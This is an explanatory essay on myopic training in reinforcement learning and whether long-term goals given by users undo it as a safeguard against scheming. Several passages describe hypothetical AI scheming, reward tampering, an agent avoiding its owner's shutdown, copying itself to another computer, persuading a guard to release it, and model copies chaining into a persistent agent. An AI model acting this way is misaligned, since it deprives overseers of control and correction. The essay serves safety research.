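# Myopic training as a safeguard when users give AI agents long-term goals

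## What myopic training is, and what it was meant to prevent

Myopic, or short-sighted, training scores an AI system only on the near-term results of its actions. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward. AI safety researchers saw it as a possible safeguard because a system that is never rewarded for distant results during training might not learn to scheme to bring them about.

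### How reinforcement learning scores an agent

An agent is a program that acts in steps. At each step it receives an observation, such as the text of an email, and takes an action, such as typing a line of reply. Its policy is the rule that determines the next action from everything that has happened so far. In current systems the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The developers add a reward, a number that measures how well things are going at each step. In the standard account, given in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), the agent's objective is to select actions that maximise the average or discounted reward.

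Training runs in episodes, which are bounded runs after which the training software scores the system and updates it. For example, developers might train an agent on ten-minute office tasks, such as answering a customer's complaint or repairing a broken checkout page. When the ten minutes run out, a grader scores the result. For each action the agent took, the software then adds up the reward that came after it and adjusts the agent's weights slightly. Actions followed by more reward than usual become more likely in similar situations, and those followed by less become less likely. Over many thousands of episodes, these small adjustments make the agent better at its tasks.

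The difficult part is credit assignment, or working out which earlier actions caused a later result. When an agent wins a game of Go, some of its moves helped and others were mistakes, but the final score alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

The software also needs a rule for how far forward to add. One such rule is the truncated return:

G_t = Σ γ^k · r_(t+k), with k running from 0 to h − 1

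Here r_t is the reward at the step when the agent acts, r_(t+1) is the reward one step later, and so on. The number h is the training horizon, which sets how far ahead an action's consequences can affect the update for that action. The sum leaves out rewards that come h or more steps later. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards gradually instead of cutting them off. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its full value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1 percent. Setting γ to 0 has the same effect as setting h to 1, since only the immediate reward counts. Myopic training is training with a short horizon, which can be as short as a single step.

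The online essay *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates the difference with a toy example. An agent can press a button that gives it 1 point now but takes away 10 points in the next round. If h is 1, pressing scores 1 and not pressing scores 0, so training makes pressing more likely. If h is 2, pressing scores 1 − 10γ, which is negative for any γ above 0.1, so training makes pressing less likely.

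The training horizon is easy to confuse with the task horizon, which is how long a task takes, often measured by how long a skilled person would need. The two can differ. If developers split a month-long project into minutes and rewarded each minute on its own, the task horizon would be a month and the training horizon a minute.

### Three things called myopia

In this literature, "myopic" refers to three different properties. The first is a short training horizon, which is a feature of how developers train the system. The second is short-sighted reasoning, meaning that the finished system does not think about the distant consequences of its actions. The third is indifference, meaning that distant consequences do not affect the system's choices, even if it foresees them. Neither of the first two properties implies the next.

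*Open Problems with Myopia* argues that myopic training might produce myopic thinking but is not enough to guarantee it. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a long report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour in training, describes a company that wants an AI to look after its long-term profit. Rather than wait years for the results, the company rewards the AI straight away for actions that look good for long-run profit. The training horizon is short, but the agent that scores best may well be the one that thinks hardest about the long run, because the graders are trying to judge long-run effects. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, build a training method on judgements of this kind, which they call non-myopic approval. They also point out that foresight can arise without such judgements, since language models learn by predicting one small piece of text at a time and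 still write coherent paragraphs.

Short-sighted reasoning also doesn't imply indifference to the distant future. A man may want his grandchildren to be comfortable but never work out what he would have to save. An AI system in the same position would look just like an indifferent one until somebody gave it a forecasting tool or more time to think. It is also possible to reason about the distant future without caring about it, and this matters a good deal for AI agents. For example, a hired engineer can carefully model a coastline in 2100 with no stake in the answer.

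Carlsmith also argues that short training may not directly produce indifference to later outcomes, whatever it does to reasoning. Suppose developers train a model to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes. It could learn the goal "get coins in the next ten minutes" or the goal "get coins over all time". Both may earn the same reward, in which case the goal it learns depends on something else, such as which is simpler for the network to represent. He compares this with evolution, which has only run for a few billion years and so cannot have selected anyone for effects a trillion years out, yet some people do worry about the next trillion years.

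Experimental evidence supports the broader point that reward does not determine which goal an agent learns. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which always sat at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right. This result concerns space, not time, so it does not show that agents pick up long-term goals from short tasks, but it does show that an agent can score well in training on a goal its developers never intended.

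A system that cares only about its present reward can still act as though it cared about the future. *Open Problems with Myopia* changes the button so that pressing it takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that sees more than a 10 percent chance that it is already past that step will leave the button alone, purely to protect its present reward.

### Where an episode really ends

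If the safeguard depends on a short horizon, someone has to check that the horizon is short. Carlsmith separates two meanings of "episode" for this purpose. The intuitive episode is a natural unit that developers choose to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the period after an action over which training directly pressures the model to care about results. Consequences after that period cannot affect the training updates. If a company trains a model from January 1 to July 1 and then stops, the incentivized episode cannot be longer than six months, and it may be far shorter.

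The two often coincide, but not always. Carlsmith reports a 2020 test of simple agents by Krueger and colleagues. Each day, which counts as one episode, the agent can take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Agents that learned by policy gradients, the kind of update described earlier, took the point, so the label was accurate for them. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth, was also supposed to ignore future episodes, but with some settings it learned to give the points to the next day's agent almost 90 percent of the time.

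Commercial systems can have the same problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) looks at recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or post. A common design predicts some long-term measure for each item, then shows the item with the highest prediction. Each choice looks myopic, but the company repeatedly deploys the system, collects the long-term results and retrains on them. Under mild assumptions, this loop eventually produces the same behavior as ordinary far-sighted reinforcement learning. When the paper came out, nobody had yet studied how strong this effect is in practice.

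An agent trained on ten-minute tasks can therefore have a training horizon longer than ten minutes. If the developers of the office agent train twenty versions and keep the one whose customers are still around after a month, results a month away have shaped the agent they ship. This selection probably shapes the agent much less than the training updates do, but it still has some effect.

A beyond-episode goal is a goal about outcomes after the training horizon. A schemer, in Carlsmith's sense, is a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later and use it to pursue such a goal. Schemers are hard to catch because they behave well on the tests people design to expose them.

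### Why distant goals are the worrying ones

Beyond-episode goals worry people because of instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals give reasons for the same subgoals. An agent trying to sell shoes and an agent trying to cure malaria would both fail if somebody switched them off, and both would do better with more money and computing power. Leike and colleagues list several such incentives, including incentives to avoid shutdown, disable monitoring and get around containment. These incentives are stronger for longer-term goals. Suppose an agent can spend an hour obtaining extra computing access that will save it one minute of work a day. The hour is wasted if the goal ends tonight, but over a year the access saves about six hours. Shutdown also prevents more work when most of it still lies ahead, and over a year people have many more chances to attempt it.

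Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove a narrow version of this for the training process. An ordinary reinforcement learner has an incentive to control every later state and reward in the episode, but a learner whose training optimises one step at a time has no such incentive beyond the current step.

Short-term goals can still be dangerous. Carlsmith notes that a model trying only to get reward on the current episode might deceive people to get it, or even try to escape, particularly if the episode is long.

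### The original hope

The hope behind myopic training, in its simplest form, is that training does not directly teach behaviour it never rewards. Leike and colleagues gave an early version of this argument in 2018, while briefly discussing alternatives to their own proposal. They wrote that myopic agents have no incentive to carry out long-term plans or to accept a loss now for a gain later. Since many of the feared behaviours take several steps to pay off, such agents might be less prone to them. Methods for training them already existed. With TAMER, for example, a person watches the agent and rates its individual actions, and could teach it a backflip this way without being able to do one. Leike and colleagues acknowledged that this approach reduces performance, because the person has to do the credit assignment, judging how much each action contributes to later results.

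David Lindner, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote *MONA*, explained in an interview with Filan (2025) how myopic training discourages an agent from tampering with its own reward signal. Such tampering typically takes effort at one step and brings reward at a later one. Under myopic training, the later reward never reinforces the earlier action. If the preparatory step also looks strange to the grader, the agent gets no reward for taking it.

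Training may actively discourage distant goals. If the office agent spent three of its ten minutes arranging things for next week, it would have less time for the customer's complaint and would probably score worse. Carlsmith counts this as a real force against scheming, at least until the model understands that it is in training and that a good score now may serve its plans later. A schemer would then do the task well on purpose. He puts the chance of scheming at roughly 25 percent, which he acknowledges is a personal judgement, for a goal-directed, somewhat better-than-human model that understands its own situation and whose developers used standard methods on varied long-horizon tasks. He names shorter tasks as one fairly simple way to lower that chance. He also thinks that training for long-term goals makes beyond-episode goals more likely, whether developers use long episodes or short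 ones with far-sighted grading.

Training with a short horizon removes one source of long-term scheming, probably an important one, but leaves any others in place. In the same interview, Filan distinguishes bad behaviour that training rewarded from bad behaviour that the model started out with and that training never removed. Lindner agrees that his method mostly addresses the rewarded kind.

Long-term goals can also come from the user. Suppose the owner of an online shop gives the office agent control of stock, prices and advertising, and tells it to maximise the shop's profit over the next year. This is an instructed goal, meaning one that arrives in the prompt rather than one that training put into the weights. A year contains 52,560 ten-minute periods, so the goal extends far beyond anything the agent's training could have rewarded. Even if the developers succeeded in producing an agent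 with no long-term goals of its own, it now has one, along with whatever reasons that goal gives it to stay switched on and get a bigger budget. However, the agent has never practised anything longer than ten minutes, and it may lack horizon generalization, the ability to succeed at tasks longer than the ones it trained on. Does a short training horizon still protect anyone when users can supply long-term goals?

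## The case that users' instructions undo myopic training

People buy AI agents to carry out instructions, and many of the instructions they would like to give concern the distant future. Carlsmith expects strong pressure in this direction, because what a company wants is often something like the highest possible profit over the next year. The argument against relying on myopic training starts from requests of this kind. It has four steps:

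1. Short episodes reward the agent for carrying out instructions.
2. From them the agent learns a general disposition to bring about whatever outcome an instruction names.
3. An instruction can name an outcome at any date.
4. The agent has the skill and memory to act on such an instruction.

If all four are true, then after release the shop agent with its year-long goal really does pursue a distant outcome. It also has the usual instrumental reasons to stay switched on and seek a bigger budget, although nobody trained it to pursue either.

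### From obedience to distant goals

Few people would dispute that short episodes reward following instructions. The office agent receives an instruction in a message, such as to calm an angry customer or repair a checkout page, and the grader scores how well the agent followed it.

It is less obvious what the agent learns from this. It could learn thousands of separate rules, such as one for complaints and one for checkout pages, or a single rule, "do what the message asks". The single rule is shorter and still works when a message asks for something new, so training on a wide variety of tasks plausibly favours it. Carlsmith points out that when people are given a description of an unfamiliar task, they can reason about how to do it and often do a decent job the first time. He expects AI systems that match people across many kinds of task to have the same ability.

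The goal "do what the message asks" doesn't include a ten-minute limit. Carlsmith suggests that goals may not have time limits by default, and that making a model indifferent to everything after a certain point would therefore take extra work. A model that gets five minutes for each maths problem might learn the goal of getting the problem solved, and it could still have that goal in the sixth minute. Developers may not want to do the extra work. For example, a company that uses short conversations to train a chatbot to refuse to help with bombs wants it to refuse even if the bomb would not go off for ten years.

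The agent might also learn a limit in some unit other than calendar time. Carlsmith gives the example of an assistant with a budget of 100 clicks or keystrokes per task. Those 100 clicks might take ten minutes in training, but an agent in the shop that made two clicks a week and then waited for the owner could work towards a goal 50 weeks away without exceeding its budget.

The training penalty on distant goals is little help here, because it only affects a model that brings its own distant goal to a short task. A perfectly obedient agent would do short tasks when asked to, so it would never incur the penalty, no matter how far ahead it would work if a user requested it.

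Developers could try to train out the model's willingness to give up gains now for larger gains later. For unwanted long-term goals, Carlsmith suggests offering the model a chance to give up some gold coins now for more later, and updating against it whenever it accepts. He thinks this works best before the model understands that it is in training, since afterwards it might refuse the offer just to hide its goals. Instructed goals pose another problem, because the customer asked for the trade. An agent that learned never to give up profit this week for profit next year would be safer in one respect but bad at the job the customer bought it for.

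### Why the training horizon does not bind a finished agent

The training horizon limits only the agent's updates during training. Once the developers stop training and release the agent, the updates end, so the horizon no longer limits anything. The agent can then spend three months working on next year's business without being updated.

A myopically trained agent given a long-term goal is like a chess player who has only ever played three-minute games. Losing hundreds of games by thinking too slowly doesn't prevent him from starting a game by post that will take a year, though he may not play it well.

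Retraining the agent on the shop's yearly profit would extend the training horizon to at least a year. Without that retraining, the agent can still spend the year pursuing the owner's goal, but no training update will depend on the year's results.

Carlsmith thinks the market may push developers towards agents of this kind. A company can't teach a model to maximise yearly profit by running many year-long episodes, because there isn't enough time. It may instead build what he calls language model agents, which use trained models as components, and do little training of the whole system on whether it achieves users' goals. He thinks such agents could still behave like schemers, though they would not meet his definition of schemers.

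The shop agent, for example, hid nothing from its graders in training. Even a perfect test for hidden long-term goals would have found none, because the agent had no such goal until the owner typed her message. Passing such a test is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an agent that takes on goals from its users than for one whose goals stay the same after release.

### How a distant goal gets in

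Users' instructions could undo myopic training most directly by supplying a long-term goal. Carlsmith describes a common picture of AI systems in which a "goal-pursuing engine", made up of knowledge, planning ability and other skills, works on whatever is in a separate "goal slot". If this picture is right, myopic training could leave nothing long-term in the slot, but the owner's message would then put a year's profit there, and the same engine would pursue it.

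Carlsmith doubts that real neural networks divide so neatly, partly because people don't seem to. A bond trader may do very well on habits and gut instinct that would mislead him if he switched to cryptocurrency. Similarly, an agent whose skill consists largely of habits suited to ten-minute tasks could accept the goal of running a shop for a year without being able to redirect all of that skill towards it, because the instruction would not supply the habits that the job requires.

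Models can also learn long-term planning by imitation. Before any reinforcement learning, developers train a language model to predict huge amounts of text, much of it by or about people who save for their children's schooling, plan military campaigns or plant orchards. To predict such text well, the model has to learn, to some extent, how these people plan.

After myopic training, a prompt can still lead an agent to play a character with long-term plans. A shop owner might tell the agent to run the shop like a patient grocer who means to leave it to her daughter. An agent that played the part well would turn down a quick profit that drove away regular customers. The agent could also take on a character nobody requested. Users have found prompts that lead chatbots to stay in character at the expense of their safety training, and human writing includes AI characters that plot their escape.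 However, the grocer's long-term plans will stop influencing the shop if the agent drops the character after an afternoon.

A distant goal can also carry over from one run to the next in saved notes. Suppose an agent works for ten minutes, writes a file for the next run, and then forgets everything. The file records the goal, what the agent has tried and what to do next. The agent can pursue the goal for years this way, even though no single run is longer than a training episode.

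The online essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* describes an imaginary case of this. A user has a text model that has no wishes of its own, has no memory, and can sustain only about ten seconds of connected thought at a time. He asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends buying them online. When he asks for a better way, the model writes a short program. The program prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it for code to carry out each one, and runs the code.

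The user decides not to run the program. If he had, it might have crashed or placed many orders. But the essay also describes a worse outcome, in which one of the many copies of the model adds a step that passes the remaining time to later copies, and another starts saving results to a database on disk. The short runs then share a memory and together work like one long-lived agent, although the model itself can think no further ahead than before.

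This is a story, so it isn't evidence that a real model would write such a program. One reader commented that text models can already pass information to their future selves by writing text they will read back. The author replied that this ability isn't enough, because almost nothing in the training text would have encouraged the habit.

Commercial agents don't depend on the habit, since their developers can build in the loop and the storage. *KLong* (2026), a paper on training agents for extremely long tasks, describes current language model agents as models combined with memory, tools and planning. Some people were also happy to run model-written commands much earlier. Another reader of the paperclip essay pointed to a tool that used GPT-3, a 2020 language model, to let people operate their computers in plain English.

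Limiting what the agent can look back on may not prevent this either. In a written dialogue between the AI researchers Ngo and Yudkowsky from 2021, Yudkowsky considered such a limit one of the obvious tactics for reducing danger, but noted that it fails if anything the system can still see reveals past events. A file of notes would reveal them, since its purpose is to record what happened earlier.

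### Carlsmith's concession

Some of the strongest support for the argument comes from Carlsmith, who thinks that AI systems with short-term goals could do a lot of useful safety research, such as finding bugs, running brief experiments and drafting papers for people to check. He lists reasons why someone might accept this and still not feel reassured, including the worry that a powerful agent with a short-term focus "can be fairly easily turned into a dangerous long-term optimizer". He says in a parenthesis that he thinks this worry is correct.

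He doesn't argue for the point at length, but a footnote cites two sources, one of which is the paperclip essay. The essay's main claim is that the danger comes from a system being extremely good at finding answers that work. Building an agent is often an answer that works, so a system can recommend building one without wanting anything. When the user in the story forbids the model to call itself, it suggests that he get a second model and ask it to write the program.

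The other source is a remark by Yudkowsky in his dialogue with Ngo. Ngo had proposed a system that takes a situation and a goal and returns a plan. He thought this differed from an agent that pursues goals in its actual situation. Yudkowsky granted that a planner built only for hypothetical situations might be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. But he thought most of the difference would disappear if someone gave it the real world as its hypothetical situation.

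Nate Soares, who was moderating, then objected on behalf of other readers that the planner only describes plans that would work, whereas the frightening kind of agent carries them out. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a real difference, but replied that a single "line of outer shell command" would turn the planner into the frightening kind. A shell command is a typed instruction to a computer, and this one would execute the plan.

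He had used a comparison with cars earlier in the dialogue. An AI built to drive only red cars would have almost exactly the skill needed to drive blue ones. Developers could in principle build one that was hopeless with blue cars, but he thought the first red-car driver that training found would probably drive blue ones too. Applied to time, the comparison suggests that an agent that can plan this afternoon's work already has most of what it needs to plan next year's.

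A commenter on the paperclip essay accepted the idea of a one-line difference for a system at the limit of ability, but thought it badly misleading for realistic systems, because an agent has to keep thinking while it carries out a plan. The author replied that the program in the story did this, since it queried the model for each new action.

Both points matter for a shop. A complete plan made in January would be little use in June if the main supplier had gone bankrupt in March. Software that consults the model every morning would solve this, provided the model could identify which parts of the old plan were still worth keeping.

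Both of Carlsmith's sources assume a very capable system from the start. The paperclip model has better intuition than any person who ever lived, and Yudkowsky's planner produces plans that work. Carlsmith also describes the agent as "powerful". His concession therefore supports the claim that someone can direct a capable agent at a distant goal, even if it had no such goal before, but does not establish that an agent whose training never rewarded anything beyond ten minutes would have the capabilities this requires.

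In the same footnote, Carlsmith cautions that the wrong shell command can make many things dangerous. Calling something dual use, or usable for good or harm, is not the same, he writes, as saying it has all the alignment problems of what it could become. He gives the example of an aligned AI system that faithfully does what its users want. It could do terrible things for a malicious user, but its own goals would not be the problem.

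Unlike a schemer, an agent that acquires distant goals only from its instructions has no reason to fake good behaviour on tests before it receives those instructions. Developers can give it a long-term goal in a test shop, watch what it does and restrict its permissions accordingly. Testing is less straightforward once it has the goal, since an agent that wants a year's profit might have a reason to hide whatever would get it shut down.

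The dual-use caveat is less reassuring when the dangerous instruction is an ordinary one. The shop owner asked for profit, the kind of goal Carlsmith expects businesses to have. She doesn't intend to turn a harmless tool into a weapon, which is what "dual use" usually brings to mind. A company that sells AI agents would lose few sales by refusing to serve terrorists, but it can't refuse everyone who wants a profitable year.

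### Where the argument could fail

The agent may have learned to bring about whatever the message names, but a serious alternative explanation is that it learned to please whoever grades the session. Either kind of agent would do well on ten-minute tasks. Both would repair the checkout page and write the customer a polite reply, so their scores would not distinguish them. They would act differently if the owner asked for a year's profit. An agent trying to earn that profit would start looking for reliable suppliers and ways to keep regular customers. An agent trying only to get good marks for the session would do something that looked impressive tonight, such as drawing up a polished forecast.

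Carlsmith raises the possibility that if a company rewards a model now for actions that seem likely to increase profit later, the model might simply aim at the company's present assessment of its work. Such an agent would not care about later profit, so it would not have that reason to resist being switched off. The argument would then fail because it assumes that training teaches a general disposition to bring about the named outcome. It is hard to predict what such an agent would do after release, when there may be no grader.

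The agent may also have learned something messier than either of these. Carlsmith thinks pressure to adapt to many environments favours explicit reasoning about means and ends, while pressure to work quickly in a narrow range of environments favours local habits. An agent that had only ever answered complaints would probably have habits suited to complaints, and might handle a request for a year's profit badly. One that had trained on thousands of kinds of task would be more likely to work out how to pursue an unfamiliar goal. The argument is therefore strongest for general-purpose agents, which customers are also most likely to trust with a whole business.

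Whether the agent has the necessary skill and memory is an empirical question. To pursue a year's profit, it would have to remember in June why it dropped a supplier in February, recognise when a price rise was failing, and keep to its goal while receiving thousands of requests for other things.

Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about this before today's agents existed. Ngo imagined an agent trained on scientific experiments lasting a few hours or days. It would understand the data very well, but after a week or a month it would lose track of what it was doing. He reasoned that long-term memory is a specific skill, which the agent would not have acquired because its training never required it.

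Yudkowsky responded with the example of Transformer-XL, an earlier language model. As he recalled, it had trained with a window of about 380 tokens, or small pieces of text, and then worked with a window of about 4,000. Ngo didn't find a tenfold increase surprising. Yudkowsky said a hundredfold increase wouldn't surprise him either. Ngo said it would surprise him a little, though he assumed it would happen eventually.

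Even a hundredfold increase would extend the office agent's horizon from ten minutes to only about 17 hours. Reaching a year would take an increase of more than 50,000 times. The comparison is loose, since using a longer stretch of text is different from running a shop for longer. But it shows how large an increase the argument depends on when the training horizon is very short and the user's goal is very distant. If the agent had trained on week-long tasks, a year would be only 52 times longer.

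Notes and better memory would reduce the gap but might not close it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026), a study of how agents fail as tasks get longer, cites earlier work to argue that long context windows, which let a model take in more text at once, do not by themselves fix long-range reasoning. *KLong* similarly says that managing the context and retrieving stored documents help agents with long tasks without improving their underlying ability to do them. Both claims come from brief reviews of other research, so they carry less weight than an experiment designed to test the question. If they are right, a chain of notes could preserve the owner's goal all year while the agent pursued it rather badly. Experiments that train agents on short tasks and then test them on long ones measure more directly how much skill carries over.

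There are three main replies to the argument. The first is that the agent would lack the skill to pursue long-term goals, because that skill takes long-term training. The second is that the agent need not care about distant outcomes, since it could serve a long-term goal while seeking only approval for its next step. The third is that even if the agent has both the skill and the distant goal, a goal it adopts afresh each session is less dangerous than one that training put into its weights.

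## The case that long-term competence needs long-term training

The first reply to the argument is based on the point that typing a year-long goal into a prompt does not make an agent good at pursuing it. Someone who gives this reply can accept that the shop agent takes on the owner's goal, and even that it has some of the skill and memory the goal requires. They deny the strong form of the fourth step, which is that the agent would pursue a year's profit about as well as it repairs a checkout page.

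### Why later results carry no weight in training

The reply starts from the policy-gradient update, which changes the agent's weights, written θ, by

Δθ = α · Σ_t G_t · ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | x_t)

Here π_θ(a_t | x_t) is the probability that the agent takes action a_t after seeing x_t. The term ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | x_t) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely, and α is a small number that keeps each change small. G_t is the truncated return, and it determines how far the weights move in that direction. It can also be written as a sum over all later rewards:

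G_t = Σ w_k · r_(t+k), where w_k = γ^k if k < h, and w_k = 0 if k ≥ h

A reward that comes k steps after an action affects the update for that action only through the product w_k · r_(t+k). Once k reaches the training horizon h, the weight w_k is zero, so even a large reward has no effect on that update.

Suppose the shop agent is serving a customer who wants running shoes. It can push him to add some laces, which earns 2 points immediately. Or it can ask what he needs the shoes for, which earns nothing now but 10 points five steps later, when he orders a second pair. All other rewards are the same either way, and γ is 1.

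| Training horizon | Return for pushing laces | Return for asking | Action that training reinforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 1 | 2 | 0 | Pushing laces |
| h = 5 | 2 | 0 | Pushing laces |
| h = 6 | 2 | 10 | Asking |

Suppose a single adjustable number θ controls the choice, and the agent asks with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The average update to θ is then α · p(1 − p) · (return for asking − return for laces). If the agent starts at 50 percent and α is 0.1, one average update at h = 1 changes θ by −0.05, which lowers the probability of asking to 48.8 percent. At h = 6, it changes θ by +0.2, which raises the probability to 55 percent. After many updates, the agent trained at h = 1 almost always pushes laces, and the agent trained at h = 6 almost always asks.

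The update at h = 1 would be exactly the same if the second order were worth 10,000 points instead of 10, or if asking led to a loss of 10,000 points. A longer horizon helps only if the discount is mild, since at h = 6 training still favors the laces when γ is below about 0.72.

This derivation doesn't prove that a myopically trained agent has no long-term skill. The same weights control what the agent does on short and long tasks, so an agent that learned to ask good questions because they helped within ten minutes might also ask good questions throughout a year-long task. But training never rewarded the year's results, so any skill at producing them has to transfer from elsewhere, such as short tasks or earlier training text. Experiments are needed to find out how much transfers. Non-myopic approval could also get around the derivation, because it rewards the agent immediately based on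 the grader's forecast of later results.

Training long-term skill directly is also difficult because the training signal may shrink exponentially as the horizon grows, as Barak and Edelman point out in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, a 2022 essay on whether people could lose control of AI. Suppose an agent gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 2 percent chance of leading to a dead end. It will get through 10 steps about 82 percent of the time and 100 steps about 13 percent of the time. It will get through 500 steps only about once in 24,000 attempts, so it will hardly ever see the reward it is supposed to learn from. An agent running a shop also can't go back to an earlier month and try a different decision, the way chess software can go back to an earlier position and try another move.

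Barak and Edelman doubt that learning the job after release would change an agent much. They estimate that a worker reads or hears about 2 million tokens a year, whereas a future AI system might train on a trillion. The worker would need about 500,000 years to catch up (their essay gives 5 million, which appears to be an error). A year in the shop would therefore add very little to what the agent has already absorbed, and they expect training to determine many of its basic abilities. However, a small amount of experience can matter a lot if the agent has no other experience of that kind.

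### Rare shocks and slow drift

Short episodes also leave out many of the things that ruin businesses. A ten-minute episode will rarely include the start of a recession or a supplier's bankruptcy, and other failures develop too slowly to show up in one. For example, if the shop agent hands its advertising to a second program and judges that program by clicks, the program may gradually learn to buy worthless clicks, and the owner might not notice for months.

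Suppose a serious shock hits the shop once every five years on average. A year-long run has about an 18 percent chance of including one, while a ten-minute episode has about a 1 in 263,000 chance of including the start of one.

Running more short episodes doesn't solve this. A million ten-minute episodes add up to about 19 years, so around four would include the start of a shock, about as many as in 19 year-long runs. But in a year-long run, an agent that had kept no cash in reserve might go bankrupt before the end, and the training update would then penalize its earlier spending. A ten-minute episode would end before the bankruptcy, so the update couldn't take it into account. Since cash in reserve earns nothing, training on short episodes would, if anything, teach the agent to spend it.

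Similar reasoning applies to dealing with people. An AI system trained only on fifteen-minute conversations would probably learn what reassures people and which lies they spot immediately. It might not learn that people compare notes afterwards, or what makes them organise against someone who has misled them. Such a system could do a lot of damage in fifteen minutes, but it would struggle to keep up a deception for a year.

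Some long tasks are only short tasks repeated. A long train journey consists of many stretches of sitting in a moving vehicle, so someone who understands one stretch understands most of the journey. Reordering socks every week for a year is similar. The argument from shocks applies to the parts of the job that aren't short tasks repeated.

Critics of this argument point out that the agent in the example above would face no shock in about four years out of five, and that people are also bad at preparing for rare events. They also argue that a model trained on centuries of financial history may have learned more about crashes than a shopkeeper who has lived through one, and that more time can make a task easier, because the agent can correct mistakes, try again or hire an expert.

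A defender of the argument replied that reading about earlier crises isn't always enough, since generals who have studied every previous war still lose in new ways. I'm not sure who is right about shops, and the answer probably differs between selling socks and selling fashion.

The dispute also matters for safety. Having plenty of resources is the simplest protection against shocks, so an agent that had learned to prepare for shocks would have one more reason to gather resources.

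### Lacking the skill or lacking the drive

The reply has two versions, which support different kinds of confidence. In the capability version, the shop agent will be bad at year-long goals. It will order too much stock in February, lose track of why it changed suppliers and run out of cash in the autumn. In the motivation version, the agent may plan the year well but lack the drive to treat everything around it, including its owner, as a means to the goal.

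Suppose the owner wants to switch the agent off for a weekend while she moves her files. An agent driven to maximise the year's profit would look for a way to avoid losing two days of sales. The kind of agent the motivation version describes would include the shutdown in its plan and stop on Friday.

Alec Harris's 2026 online essay, *Power-seeking agents will likely be developed*, supports the motivation version. According to the summary in PulseAugur's *AI models likely to develop power-seeking behavior with advanced training*, Harris's main claim is that today's language models mostly work as simulators, which continue a text the way their training data would, and that this insulates them from seeking power. Harris argues that long-horizon reinforcement learning will turn them into consequentialists, which choose actions for their effects.

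The claim about simulators depends on how developers train models to predict text. The training software treats the earlier words as fixed, so it never rewards a prediction for making later words easier to predict. Barak and Edelman give the example of a text that repeats "blah". After about ten repetitions, the next word is very easy to guess, so a model that maximized its total score could make a few bad guesses at the start, write "blah" forever and score almost perfectly from then on. GPT-3 didn't do this, because its training scored each word separately.

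A simulator can still seek power if it is imitating somebody who does, but it has no general tendency to gather resources to predict text better.

Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning credits an action with rewards that come later. Harris distinguishes three dimensions of training that push a model towards consequentialism: the share of computing power that goes to reinforcement learning instead of imitation, the length of the tasks, and how much general problem-solving they demand. The last affects whether the habit of working backwards from results spreads from one kind of task to others. As tasks get shorter, an action's score depends less on its later effects and more on its own merits. The agent then comes to resemble someone who follows rules of conduct more than someone who calculates outcomes.

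Myopic training limits only the second dimension. A company could use most of its computing power on ten-minute tasks that require a lot of ingenuity, and each task may include hundreds of actions. An agent that finds a locked file in the second minute and gets round the lock in the fourth has practised treating obstacles as things to remove. The motivation version is therefore much stronger for an agent that was scored on each step separately in training than for one that was scored on ten minutes at a time.

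Harris also thinks that imitation gives some protection even when developers add a fair amount of reinforcement learning. Imitation comes first and seems to shape the model more strongly, and being decent rarely makes a model worse at mathematics. He expects that developers will eventually do enough reinforcement learning to overcome this protection. His overall conclusion is pessimistic, but his reasons imply that holding back long-horizon training would help.

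The main doubt about the motivation version is whether an agent can plan well without being ruthless. People often can, as when a builder plans a two-year project in detail but leaves quietly if the client dismisses him. But a good plan for the year has to deal with interruptions, and an agent that plans well will notice that being switched off is one. It would then need some other reason to accept being switched off, such as having learned that the owner's wishes come first.

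The last step in Harris's argument, from consequentialism to seeking power, is also open to doubt. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines leading defences of instrumental convergence and argues that none establishes a version strong enough to support the fear that AI systems will disempower humanity. If he is right, even an agent with plenty of long-horizon training might not seek much power. The shop agent would then be less worrying, but there would also be much less reason to train it myopically.

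### When safety comes from being bad at the job

If the capability version is true, the agent is safe because it can't reliably produce the profitable year its owner asked for. Any improvement that made it useful for this job would also weaken her protection against an agent that schemes for profit.

Leike and colleagues expected myopic training to reduce performance, partly by making agents less ingenious. Their paper mentions a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in its favour. A person rating AlphaGo's moves one at a time might well have rated it poorly. Leike and colleagues also pointed out that myopic training leaves the user responsible for avoiding harmful long-term consequences. They wanted safe methods to cost no more and perform no worse than unsafe ones, so that nobody would have a reason to build unsafe ones.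 The capability version can't meet that standard for year-long work.

An agent that lacks long-term competence can still do harm. It might run a shop badly over a year and empty the shop's bank account. Some dangerous actions also take little time. An agent might be able to copy itself onto another computer within fifteen minutes and work out what to do next from there, so being bad at year-long tasks would not prevent its escape.

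Another objection is that the model may have already learned the missing skill by predicting text, before reinforcement learning began. A history book can cover a ten-year slump in an hour's reading and identify the causes that mattered.

Short tasks can also require an understanding of long-term plans. An agent with fifteen minutes to persuade a guard to let it out would benefit from knowing that the guard hates his job and plans to resign in three months, even though the agent has no plans of its own for next year.

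Some agents plan by searching ahead through a learned model of the world, and in some designs a single number determines how far ahead they search. If the model is accurate over long periods, an engineer could turn a fifteen-minute planner into a one-year planner by changing that number. But it may not be, because the model learns from short episodes about things that change within fifteen minutes, and it may have to learn about slower changes from books.

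Knowing about long projects is still different from being good at them. Someone who has read fifty memoirs by shopkeepers has a head start over someone who has read none, but most people would want her to run a stall for a while before giving her the shop. The objection shows that the zero-weight derivation leaves the agent's starting level open, but that level could still be low.

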